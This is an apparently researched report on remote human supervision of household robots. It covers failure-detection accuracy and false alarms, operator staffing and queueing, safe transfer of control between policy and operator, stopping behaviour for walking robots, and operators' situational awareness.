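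| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, progress timer, simulated π0.5 policy | 52% | 7% | On average at step 129 of 220 |

A home service should plan for something closer to the real-robot result than to the simulated 99 percent, though the real-robot result rests on 19 attempts. In a second real task, stacking cups, the same approach caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first.

Detecting failures early is even harder. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures their detector caught before or just as they happened, averaged over all settings with a false alarm rate of up to 40 percent. On a real robot, it caught an average of 48 percent of failures in familiar tasks and 26 percent in new ones. Flagging runs at random would catch at most 20 percent on average.

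Many papers instead report a single overall score, the chance that the detector rates a failed run higher than a successful one. *SAFE* reaches 78 percent on unseen simulated tasks, against 74 percent for the best alternative and 50 percent for guessing. Such scores can make a detector look better than it is. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so counting steps was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. When they used only the early part of each run, the progress timer's score fell from 98 percent to 64 percent. The false-alarm rate and the warning time are more informative for a buyer.

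An alarm also has to come while someone can still save the task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed simulator runs from saved moments in each run. Only 14 runs had a moment from which the policy, left to continue, met their test for at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, lets go if necessary and backs away, raised the number to 34. For every detector, more than half of the alarms that could be compared came after the last moment from which the policy could have recovered by itself. A human operator can do far more than a fixed script and would presumably save more of these runs, but the researchers did not test this.

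They also calculated that if every alarm makes the robot stop and start again, even a detector that catches every real problem could have only 2.0 to 3.3 percent false alarms before the needless restarts outweighed its benefit. Calling an operator to look carries a smaller penalty than a restart, so a home service can tolerate more false alarms.

### Why most calls can be false

Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and 2 percent of them fail. Its detector catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other tasks.

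| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task fails | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Task succeeds | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The operator gets 67 calls, of which 18 are real, or about 27 percent. In general, if p is the share of tasks that fail, D the share of failures that the detector catches and F the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of calls that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Podolinsky and colleagues recommend reporting the share of alarms that are real because it helps an operator interpret an alarm. This share depends heavily on how often the policy fails. In the simulation by Ahmed and colleagues, 30 percent of attempts failed because the researchers had moved and rotated objects to make the task harder. At that failure rate, if a detector caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 3 percent of successful attempts, about 93 percent of its alarms would be real.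 If the policy failed on 2 percent of attempts, only 40 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Household policies currently fail more than 2 percent of the time. Physical Intelligence reported a 25 percent failure rate for harder laundry such as jeans, and at that rate the detector in the table would give 225 true alarms and about 38 false ones. Most calls may therefore be for actual failures at first, but the share of false alarms will grow as the policy improves unless the detector improves too. If the policy's failure rate falls to 2 percent and the detector's false-alarm rate rises to 26.5 percent in unfamiliar homes, only about 6 percent of calls would be for actual failures.

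It may be acceptable for only 27 percent of calls to involve a genuine failure. If a call takes 10 seconds, the company pays for 37 seconds of work per genuine failure, which is cheap compared with a broken dishwasher. The greater risk is that an operator who finds nothing wrong in almost three out of four calls will start dismissing them without checking. Each false call may also show her the inside of someone's home unnecessarily.

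### How many robots one operator can serve

Twenty robots that each need help 6 times an hour make 120 calls an hour. At 10 seconds per call, that is 1,200 seconds of work in every 3,600, so one operator is busy a third of the time. Robots still have to wait occasionally, because calls come at irregular intervals. The simplest queueing model assumes that calls arrive independently and that their lengths vary randomly around an average S. If ρ is the share of time the operator is busy,

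average wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10 × (1/3) / (2/3) = 5 seconds

The wait rises steeply with S, which must include the time the operator needs to understand the scene. If that adds 10 seconds to each call, she is busy two thirds of the time and the average wait becomes 40 seconds.

At 120 seconds per call, the same 120 calls make 14,400 seconds of work an hour. That fills four operators completely. With no slack to absorb a busy minute, calls would pile up until many robots stood idle, so the company needs at least five. The standard formula for several operators sharing one queue gives these waits:

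| Operators for 20 robots | Share of time busy | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80% | 66 seconds |
| 6 | 67% | 17 seconds |
| 7 | 57% | 5 seconds |

For the same 5-second wait, the fleet needs one operator if calls last 10 seconds and seven if they last two minutes, so shortening calls may save more in wages than preventing a few of them. The call rate should also include false alarms. If the 6 calls an hour were only the genuine ones, and 27 percent of all calls were genuine, the fleet would make about 447 calls an hour, too many for one operator even if each call lasted 10 seconds.

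Few published figures exist on robots per operator. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests of a single robot, that ten robots would occupy one operator between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. Waymo's roughly 70 remote advisers support more than 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most 106 seconds of staff time per ride, including idle time. A home service whose operators must steer an arm will probably need many more people per robot.

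### When many robots call at once

The waiting times above assume that robots call independently of one another. But a faulty software update or an outage at a cloud provider can stop the whole fleet at once. If all 20 robots call at the same moment, a single operator who takes 10 seconds per call reaches the last one after 190 seconds. Five operators who each take two minutes per call reach the last five robots after six minutes. *Reverse to Advance* notes that its averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

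Employing enough operators to answer every call at the busiest moment would be expensive, so the order in which they answer matters. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) describes earlier work that ranked mobile robots by the estimated time until they would stop, and *FleetAgent* (2026) addresses how to identify which driverless vehicles need an operator's attention. In homes, operators should help a robot holding a pan over a lit hob before one holding a half-folded shirt. The company can also make simultaneous calls rarer by sending each update to a few robots first.

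Each robot has to be able to wait safely for the longest time an operator might plausibly take to answer. If a six-minute wait would be dangerous during a chore, the company should not let the robot do that chore on the assumption that someone will answer at once.

### Failures that raise no alarm

A policy can be confidently wrong. For example, a robot asked for the blue cup may neatly pick up the white one. The scene is familiar, its planned actions are consistent from chunk to chunk, and the movement looks normal. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures such as ignoring an instruction or confidently stopping halfway. They add that a service working around people cannot rely on the detector alone for safety.

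Such errors may be common. *Body and Soul* (2026) found that the robot chose the wrong target in 24 percent of failures and lost track of the task's order or progress in another 19 percent. Not all of these failures would be silent, but a robot can make either mistake while moving smoothly.

A second model can look for signs that the robot is failing at its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel with two parts. One detects erratic movement, and the other is a vision-language model that judges from camera images whether the robot is making progress on the task. Combining the two can add false alarms, according to the thesis. Römer and colleagues object that vision-language models detect errors only once they are visible. An operator can still refold a badly folded shirt at that point, but it is too late to keep the robot from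 dropping a knife.

As with Waymo's freeway incidents, having more operators on call would not help with silent failures, and spot checks find few of them. If the detector misses two failures in every 1,000 tasks, as in the example above, an operator who inspects a random 5 percent of the tasks without an alarm would find about one missed failure for every 10,000 tasks performed. Spot checks are still worth doing, because a company that counts only calls for help cannot know how many failures it misses and may mistake a low intervention rate for safety.

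How far a service can rely on the robot to call for help therefore depends on what would happen if it failed without reporting it. If the robot is folding laundry, the result is a creased shirt, which the customer can report afterwards. For a chore that involves heat, blades or a child nearby, an operator should watch from start to finish until the company has measured how often its detector misses a failure.

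## Transferring control in both directions, and how it fails

When a robot requests help or an operator decides to step in, the transfer of control can itself cause an accident. The robot may be holding a glass, the policy may already have planned the next second of movement, and the operator's hands are rarely in the same position as the robot's. Returning control to the policy is at least as hard, because the policy has to continue from a scene that the operator has changed.

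### A takeover, step by step

Suppose the robot is lifting a wine glass out of the dishwasher when the stem catches on the rack. A careful takeover would go roughly like this:

1. The robot alerts an operator, with a sound as well as a message.
2. Without waiting for an answer, it slows down or holds still and keeps its grip on the glass.
3. The operator's station connects, and the software checks that video and commands are getting through.
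4. The operator looks at the scene and finds out what the robot was doing and what it is holding.
5. She moves her hands close to the robot's current pose, while the robot ignores her movements.
6. She confirms that she is ready, and the software deletes what remains of the policy's plan.
7. The robot starts to follow her commands and stops following the policy's.

Research systems often skip most of this. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Stanford in which the operator takes over just by touching the grip of a small control arm. This works because the operator has been following the robot throughout and the control arm has been copying the robot's pose. A remote operator who has just switched from a robot in another home has neither advantage.

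### Why the robot has to slow down first

Take a robot arm moving at 0.5 metres a second, a total delay of 0.2 seconds, and an operator who needs 1 second to react:

distance = 0.5 × (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.6 m

The gripper crosses the full depth of a kitchen counter before it responds to the remote operator, and then it still has to brake. Halving the network delay would shorten the distance it travels before responding by only 5 centimetres, while halving the arm's speed would shorten it by 30. The simplest protection is software on the robot that slows the arm when it requests help, since that command doesn't have to cross the internet.

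One second is also optimistic unless the operator is already watching with her hands on the controls. The best evidence on slower takeovers comes from studies of how long people take to resume control of an automated car. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of just under three seconds, in which the arm above would travel about 1.5 metres. People were faster if they had been through a takeover before, and slower if they were holding a phone or tablet. They also responded faster to alerts with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones.

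Some people take far longer than average to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. Even after taking the wheel, drivers could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, as Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014). If anything similar holds for robot arms, Weave's corrections of 5 to 10 seconds end before the operator has steady control. That might matter when freeing a wine glass, though it hardly matters when straightening a sleeve.

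The driving figures don't apply directly to household robots. A driver sits in the car, feels it move and sees the road around her, and turning the wheel always has the same effect. A remote operator has only the robot's sensors, so she will probably need longer to understand what is happening. But a robot arm over a dish rack can usually wait ten seconds while the operator looks around, and a car on a motorway can't. Professional operators also get much more practice at takeovers than the drivers in these studies. For most chores, driving research is therefore more useful as a warning that control may be shaky after a transfer than as a basis for setting deadlines. It applies most closely when the robot can't safely pause, for example when it is holding a pan of hot oil.

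### The jump at the moment of transfer

Many hand-tracking systems make the robot copy the operator's pose, so that its hand opens when hers is open. At a takeover, the robot's fingers may be gripping a glass while hers are resting open in her lap. The first command then makes the robot match her hand, and the glass falls. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their remedy, developed at ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is to copy changes in her hand rather than its pose. In simplified form, with r for the robot's hand pose, h for the operator's and t₀ for the moment of takeover,

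r(t) = r(t₀) + [h(t) − h(t₀)]

At t₀ the bracket is zero, so the robot's hand stays exactly as it was. From then on it moves only when she moves.

Li and colleagues used an existing method, which applies this formula joint by joint, as a baseline. Their own system tracks changes in the lines from the wrist to each fingertip and from the thumb to the other fingertips. At every control step, it searches for the finger pose that best reproduces those changes, while penalizing abrupt movement and fingers that come too close to each other. As the operator's fingers close, it gives more weight to where the thumb meets them, because a pinch depends on that.

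The test robot had two arms and two hands with 21 joints each. Operators wore gloves that tracked their fingers and used foot pedals to take over. In each trial, they gave the robot a stable grip on a drill or a bread clip, let the software run, and then took over three times in a row. Each method had ten trials per task. Switching directly to the operator's pose often made the robot drop the tool or let go of the drill's trigger, while the new method kept the grip in nearly every trial. The new method cut the jump in the commanded joint positions by 99.8 percent for the bread clip and by about 99 percent for the drill. The joint-by-joint formula, a simpler version of the idea, removed about 86 percent of the jump for the bread clip.

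A second test checked whether the new mapping makes the operator's work clumsier after the takeover. Two operators did ten trials per task and had control from the start.

| | Hand-in-the-Loop | Copying the operator's pose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placing small parts, average time | 42.8 s | 52.9 s |
| Placing small parts, repeated grasps in all trials | 1 | 8 |
| Picking up a drill, average time | 14.4 s | 15.5 s |
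| Picking up a drill, trigger pressed successfully | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Two failures in ten trials could be chance, but they have a plausible cause. The robot's fingers no longer correspond exactly to the operator's, and she can't feel the trigger, so she sometimes had to adapt before she could press it. The same problem could arise at home with a spray bottle or a stove knob.

Li and colleagues offer two modes of intervention. In full takeover the operator's commands dominate, which suits a policy that has gone badly wrong. In co-pilot mode the policy keeps steering and she adds small corrections. The software estimates how fast her wrist has moved over the last 0.04 seconds and adds a little of that motion to the arm's target:

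target position = policy's position + gain × wrist velocity × time step

Co-pilot mode avoids a hard switch because the added part fades to zero when the operator holds still, so she never has to find a neutral position before letting go. However, it has the same weakness as blending, so it is better for correcting a gripper that is about to miss a mug handle by a centimetre than for choosing a route around a glass.

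Other groups handle the jump in much the same way. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the first command after a takeover equals the robot's current hand pose, and only later movements of the operator's glove change it. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) adds a software check that allows the switch only when the operator's pose matches the robot's in both arms and hands, within a fixed tolerance. The robot has to hold still for a few more seconds during this check.

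Hardware can also keep the poses aligned. In Ai and colleagues' system, motors move the control arms along with the robot, so the operator's hands are in the right place as soon as she grips them. A pair of these arms costs about $2,515 in parts, a small fraction of what Tau spends on a robot. On their two-armed mobile robot, commands also shift gradually from the policy to the operator over two seconds. This smooths out any remaining mismatch, but after one second the policy she is trying to correct still supplies half of the command. If the robot is about to tip over a glass, having it copy changes in her hand's pose seems better, because this is smooth from the start and removes the policy's influence at once.

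### Movements left over from an old plan

A one-second chunk of planned actions commits an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second to half a metre of motion. If a takeover only stops the policy from making new plans, the robot still carries out the old one, and the arm doesn't respond to the operator until a moment later. If the robot follows an old plan after hand-back, it reaches for where a fork was before the operator moved it.

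The remedy is to delete the remaining plan at both transfers. Ai and colleagues do this on their single-arm robot, which also holds still after hand-back until the policy has produced a plan from new images. Executing less of each plan before replanning limits the damage if the deletion fails. That robot carries out 8 of its 16 planned movements, about 0.27 seconds of motion, before it plans again, and their mobile robot carries out half a second of motion.

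*EgoWild2Dex* blends the end of one action chunk into the start of the next, which prevents jerks during normal work. After an intervention, the designer has to make sure that no old chunk is left to blend, or the robot will partly follow a plan made for a different scene. The operator's commands can also arrive after she has released control, so the robot should discard outdated messages, as *EgoWild2Dex* does.

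### When the operator is wrong about who is in control

An operator may let go of the controls believing that the policy has resumed, while the software still assigns control to her. The robot then stands motionless over the hob with a pan in its gripper, and no one is steering it. Conversely, she may think she is steering when the policy has already resumed, and the video delay may slow her in noticing that the movements aren't hers.

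A design choice that is sensible in a lab could cause this second error in a home service. In Ai and colleagues' system, a touch sensor in the grip determines whether the operator or the policy has control. The software waits 0.3 or 0.5 seconds after the operator lets go, depending on the robot, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't return control to the policy. If the sensor stops reporting for half a second, the software assumes the operator has let go. Unless she is using another control, the policy then resumes within about a second, even though she is still holding on. Someone standing near the robot would probably notice quickly, but someone in another building might not. In a remote service, the robot should hold still when the sensor stops reporting.

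One program on the robot should select which source of commands is valid at any moment and reject commands from all others. The operator's display should show the state this program reports, not the last button she pressed. Transferring the whole robot at once also helps. When an operator touches either grip of Ai and colleagues' mobile robot, she takes control of both arms, the torso and the wheels. Liang and colleagues leave one arm to the software, which saves the operator effort but gives her more to keep track of.

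### Handing control back

To hand control back to the policy, the operator first brings the robot to a state from which the policy can continue, for example with the fork in the drawer, the gripper empty and the arm in a posture common in the training data. The software deletes any old plan, and the policy computes a new one from current images. The operator then confirms the transfer and keeps her hands on the controls while she watches the robot for the first few seconds.

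If she skips the first step, the policy may receive images unlike anything in its training data. Most training recordings show a chore in its usual order, and perhaps none shows the half-finished scene she leaves behind. The policy will still output a smooth plan, but the robot may try to pick up the same fork again or move in the wrong direction.

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, built software that determines when the policy can take back control from the operator. While the operator steers, the policy keeps planning its next actions without moving the robot. The software searches the policy's training recordings for scenes that resemble the current one and checks whether the policy's plan resembles what the robot did in them. It searches recordings of the whole chore because the operator may have already finished the step where the trouble began. The software returns control to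 the policy after two good matches in a row.

The policy has to meet a stricter standard to regain control than to keep it. While the policy is in control, the software rejects plans that score as badly as the worst 5 percent of plans in successful runs. While the operator is in control, the software rejects plans that score as badly as the worst 30 percent. With a single threshold, control would switch back and forth when the score hovered around it. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

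To test this, Tang and Zhi shifted a box by 5 centimetres so that the robot would fail to open its lid. They ran ten of these trials per method, plus ten in which the robot worked undisturbed. They compared their software with versions of two earlier methods. LazyDAgger measures how much the policy and the operator disagree, and RND-DAgger uses the same threshold for unfamiliar scenes when transferring control in either direction.

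| | Needed takeovers made | Needed hand-backs made | Hand-backs that were correct | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoIntervene, images only | 90% | 56% | 56% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 0% | None attempted | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, longer wait before hand-back | 80% | 75% | 12% | 90% |

Ten perfect runs with one lid, in a test designed by the method's inventors, are not enough to justify automatic hand-back in kitchens. In the second row, where the software used only the images and not the planned movements, almost half of its hand-backs were wrong, because a scene can look normal again before the policy has planned sensible movements. An operator who hands back control as soon as the kitchen looks right can make the same mistake.

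Automatic switching saved labour. Over two rounds of training, operators spent an average of 180 seconds per task in control when they decided every switch, compared with 123 seconds when the software decided. Tang and Zhi suggest that people sometimes keep control after they have solved the problem. For a home service, a good compromise would be to have the software suggest a hand-back and the operator confirm it.

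When operators keep watching for the first few seconds after returning control to the learned policy, each call takes longer and other robots wait longer for help. A company could save some of that time by having operators watch only briefly if the robot is handling a shirt and longer if it is handling a glass.

### When the connection or the operator's equipment fails

A lost connection can stop the commands, the video or both. If only the video stops, the operator may see a frozen image and think the robot is standing still. If the commands stop and the robot keeps repeating the last one, a moving arm keeps moving. The usual protection is a watchdog, a timer on the robot that starts the fallback when no valid message has arrived for a set time. With a limit of half a second, an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 25 centimetres before the fallback begins. A shorter limit reduces that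 distance but causes more needless stops on unreliable home Wi-Fi. *EgoWild2Dex* bridges short gaps by holding or interpolating commands, and freezes or stops the robot when operator tracking fails for longer.

The operator's equipment can fail too, and this may have ruined one of Tau's visits. A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up, according to Newsroom America's summary of the article, which appeared on 6 November 2026. Weinzierl, Tau's cofounder, blamed heat, which she said had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The company did not charge for the visit and offered a second one, which went more smoothly.

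If her explanation is right, the robot and the customer's Wi-Fi may have been working properly. A watchdog can detect that commands have stopped, but it can only make the robot wait safely. To finish the job, the company needs temperature warnings at each operator's station, spare equipment, and a colleague who can take over the robot in the middle of a task. The company also needs to tell the customer what is happening, because a robot waiting for an operator looks much like one that has broken down.

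The robot stalled, but at least it didn't fall. Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco* reports that Tau's operators steer while AI helps with balance, so the robot can probably stay upright without an operator.

### Why stopping is not always safe

*Physical AI* (2026) sets out the three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

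Cutting the power can make a robot drop what it is holding, so a category 2 stop is usually better for a robot with a glass in its gripper. But keeping a firm grip is dangerous if the gripper has closed on a child's finger, and holding still is wrong if the robot has a pan over a lit hob. The right fallback therefore depends on what the robot is holding and where it is. If the robot can't detect this reliably, the company should restrict which chores it does.

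Walking robots are harder still to stop safely, because a biped without power falls over. The usual safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, a mismatch that Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. At Siemens, they surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with industrial safety equipment, including an emergency-stop button and a light curtain that detects people entering the work area. They could use established methods to assess everything up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller, but not the robot's response, which depends on its balance software and on an onboard computer that isn't safety-rated. Home robots that walk have the same weakness and usually operate without a light curtain.

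Whether a biped can stop upright also depends on what it is doing at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, express this as a probability. For a robot in state x,

V(x) = probability of reaching a safe posture in time, with no fall or forbidden collision on the way

A network trained on large numbers of simulated emergency stops estimates V while the robot works. If the estimate falls below a chosen limit, the robot stops before it reaches a position from which it can no longer stop safely. In the experiments, the safe posture is standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. A home robot carrying a full saucepan would need a different safe posture.

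During a fast run or a sharp turn, a robot may be unable to stop upright, and forcing it to stay on its feet can be worse than a controlled fall, according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026). The paper's software estimates whether a stop can still succeed and otherwise switches to a falling strategy. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states, which leaves about 6,500 failures. The starting states came from recorded motion, much of it probably more vigorous than housework, so the failure rate in a home could be lower, though even one fall onto a toddler would be unacceptable.

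Tau's safety mode, in which the robot lies down, has an advantage over standing still because a robot on the floor can't fall if its balance software or battery fails. Lying down is the difficult part, since the robot needs working balance, a clear stretch of floor and time to put down whatever it is carrying. It also has to get up again later, and Goldberg fears it may thrash about when it does. CBS News mentions only an operator's command as a trigger, so a customer should ask whether the mode can also start automatically. A fixed or wheeled base that stands stably without power avoids most of these problems, which is a strong argument against legs in homes without stairs.

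After any fallback, a robot should not resume its task just because the connection has been restored. *Physical AI* distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. Ding and colleagues' robot stays stopped until a person has dealt with the cause and acknowledged the stop. A home robot should likewise wait until an operator has looked at the room again and repeated every step of the takeover, because a child or a pet may have come in while the connection was down.

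## Keeping the remote operator aware of the home

A remote operator can take over a robot safely only if she knows what is happening in the room around it. Researchers call this situational awareness. The standard model, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

Suppose a robot is emptying the lower rack of a dishwasher when a toddler crosses the edge of the operator's video feed and disappears behind the kitchen island. Perception means noticing the child. Understanding means realising that the child is still in the kitchen and that the open rack has knives in it. Foreseeing means expecting the child to come round the other end of the island, where the arm is about to swing. A toddler two metres away, walking at half a metre a second, reaches the robot in four seconds.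 Drivers of automated cars needed almost three seconds on average just to resume control.

A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. They would have known which digits they had entered but misunderstood what the autopilot would do with them. An operator makes a similar mistake if she sees the child leave the camera's view and concludes that the child has left the room.

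### Measuring what an operator knows

The most direct test of an operator's awareness is to freeze the task without warning, blank the screens and ask her questions such as where the child is, what the robot is holding and which way the arm will move next. Her score is the share of questions she answers correctly.

A company has to run this test in a simulator or a mock-up home, because the test pauses the scene and a real toddler would keep moving. The questions can also change the operator's behaviour, because once she has been asked about children, she will start looking out for them. She also has to answer from memory while the screen is blank, so she may get the answer wrong even if she could have found the child at a glance.

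Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier and can be done after real visits. But an operator can't report a child she never saw, and her rating will depend partly on whether the chore went well. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports from experiments with an air-defence display that people also tend to overestimate how well they notice changes. Preferences can mislead too. In *Warping the Workspace* (2026), which compared views for steering a humanoid robot, most people preferred a different view from the one with the most completed trials.

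A company could also stage an event, such as pulling a child-sized doll through the mock-up kitchen, and time the operator's reaction. This tests whether she notices in time but shows little about what she understood.

### What the operator loses by not being there

A remote operator has little of the awareness of a parent in the kitchen, who would hear the toddler, catch the movement from the corner of an eye, and know that the child always comes running when the dishwasher opens. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers only a quarter of the robot's surroundings at a time. Because the video is flat, the operator has to judge depth from size, shadow and overlap. She can't feel whether the gripper is squeezing a sponge or a wine glass, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* compares steering NEO to pouring wine with numb hands. She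 also doesn't know that the blue vase was a wedding present or that the back door doesn't latch.

A camera that turns with the operator's head makes it easier to look around. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues, 2026), 17 people steered a four-legged robot through a maze and photographed symbols on its walls. With the head-guided camera, they finished faster, reported less workload and had the robot touch the walls less than when they aimed the camera with a joystick. They captured nearly all the symbols either way.

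For work with the arms, depth seems to matter more than immersion. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Dincer, Zaremski and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation*, put 31 people in headsets and had them insert cups, stack blocks and place a wire loop. Everyone steered in the same way, and only the view changed:

- four flat camera pictures
- a cloud of about 75,000 coloured points that rebuilds the scene in three dimensions
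- the same cloud with a close-up from a camera on the robot's wrist
- live video from a two-lens camera above the robot, which gives an impression of depth

The point cloud with the close-up had the highest success rate and the fastest times. The four flat pictures were the slowest and led to the most failures, even though they were sharp and covered the scene from every side. The two-lens video felt immersive, but it performed worse than the point cloud with the close-up, and participants reported more dizziness.

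Experiments that compare headsets with ordinary screens disagree. Vats, Groshev and colleagues (2026), in *PUPPET*, had 30 people use a wheeled robot to move a plastic cylinder from a table to a shelf. These are the averages after one learning trial, except for workload, which participants rated for each setup as a whole:

| | In the room | Screen with three camera feeds | Headset with 3D replica |
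| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 72.1 s | 95.0 s | 68.7 s |
| Trials without a technician's help | 93.1% | 67.2% | 89.7% |
| Workload (1–5) | 1.96 | 2.81 | 2.26 |

Twenty of the 30 were faster with the headset than with the screen. The effect size was −0.53, on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and −1 means everyone was faster with the headset.

*The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (Moyen, Krohn and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse when 20 people had a two-armed robot fetch a bottle in a test kitchen and put it in a drawer. The headset added 142 seconds and increased workload, which the researchers attribute to poor depth perception.

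Differences in the setups probably explain much of this conflict. In Vats and colleagues' study, headset users moved the robot's arm by moving their own hand, while screen users steered it with a keyboard. The easier controls may account for much of the gain. Moyen and colleagues' participants used the same controls with and without the headset, but those without it could look around the real room, which a remote operator cannot do.

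A three-dimensional scene with a sharp close-up of the gripper is therefore the best-supported view for handling objects. But an operator who relied on it alone could miss the toddler. Dincer and colleagues' software discards every point outside a box around the work area. The replica in *PUPPET* relies on a hand-built model of the room and on markers attached to the robot and the objects, and it doesn't yet include people. A home service that adopts such a view needs to add people to it or show a wide video picture beside it. The service would also have to work without the fixed cameras and motion-capture equipment used in these laboratories.

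### Touch and delay

Cheap vibrating rings can restore a little of the sense of touch. In *ViHaTeleop*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave nine people rings, costing $1.40 each, that vibrated when the robot's fingertips pressed on something. Success rates rose in all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. The rate for moving an egg into a bowl rose from 66.7 to 80.0 percent, which could be chance with so few people (p = 0.172). Participants felt significantly more confident of their grasp, but an operator who feels surer without being much better may handle a wine glass too quickly. The participants stood beside the robot for the egg task and could see it directly, so a remote operator might gain more from the rings.

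Delay harms steering more than it harms awareness. During a 150-millisecond delay, a toddler walking at half a metre a second moves 7.5 centimetres. The operator still knows roughly where the child is, but an error of that size is enough to make the robot miss a mug handle.

Moyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which tasks took 62 percent longer when the control rate fell from 50 to 5 updates a second. At 5 updates a second the robot can wait 200 milliseconds for a new command, so the effect is related to that of network delay, although the experiment did not test network delay itself. Vats and colleagues measured a delay of only about 31 milliseconds in their laboratory. A service working over the internet is likely to have a longer delay, so it should expect worse performance from the same headset.

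### Why watching is poor preparation for taking over

Good equipment is little help to an operator whose attention has drifted. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave her the tasks they can't think how to automate. One of these is watching for faults in a system that mostly works.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, which then stopped working. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept beforehand made a major difference. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. An operator who has to choose the next plate must find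 out where the plates, the cupboard and the child are, while one who only watches can follow the arm without knowing any of this. NASA training material adds complacency, in which people stop checking a system that is usually right.

Later work broadly supports this, with one serious challenge. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes their meta-analysis of 18 studies. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but lowered awareness and made performance worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

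*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenges the view that more automation leaves operators less aware and less able to handle faults. Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a nuclear power plant simulator, varying how much of a test procedure a computer carried out for them. With more automation, the crews handled a stuck valve no worse and scored higher on the researchers' measure of awareness.

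Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed but the crews still had working automation to assist them. They also object that the awareness questions were about which readings were important rather than what the readings were. In the kitchen, the equivalent would be asking whether the child's position matters instead of where the child is. The study had only eight crews in each condition, and the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

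The objection about the valve matters most for household robots, because the automation itself is often what fails. Still, Wickens and colleagues are defending their own model, and they accept that the evidence from realistic workplaces is ambiguous. How large the effect is among home-robot operators is unknown.

If it does carry over, operators will become less aware of the home as policies improve. A Tau operator who decides where the robot vacuums has to keep the room's layout in mind, but she will no longer need to do so for vacuuming once the robot plans its own route.

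Even attentive watchers notice some problems more readily than others. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training, and they tended to step in when progress stalled. An operator who relies on that cue could miss a mistake that doesn't interrupt the robot's progress, such as loading a wool jumper into a hot wash. Depending on the task, between 30 and 48 percent of the corrections in the study were also no better than what the robot was about to do.

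### Long shifts and jumps between homes

Laboratory research on vigilance since the 1940s has generally found that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. It is uncertain how far this applies to a whole shift of robot supervision. Moyen and colleagues' participants showed no fatigue in their task scores during sessions of about two hours, but they spent much of that time steering, which is very different from six hours of mostly watching.

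An operator who answers calls from many homes keeps losing track of each scene. In the experiments that St. John and Smallman describe, people missed 30 percent of significant changes in an airspace even while watching it continuously, and up to 48 percent of those that happened during an interruption of 30 or 120 seconds. In 30 seconds a toddler can walk 15 metres, far enough to reach another room. An operator called to an unfamiliar home is even worse off, because she has no earlier picture of it to compare with what she sees now.

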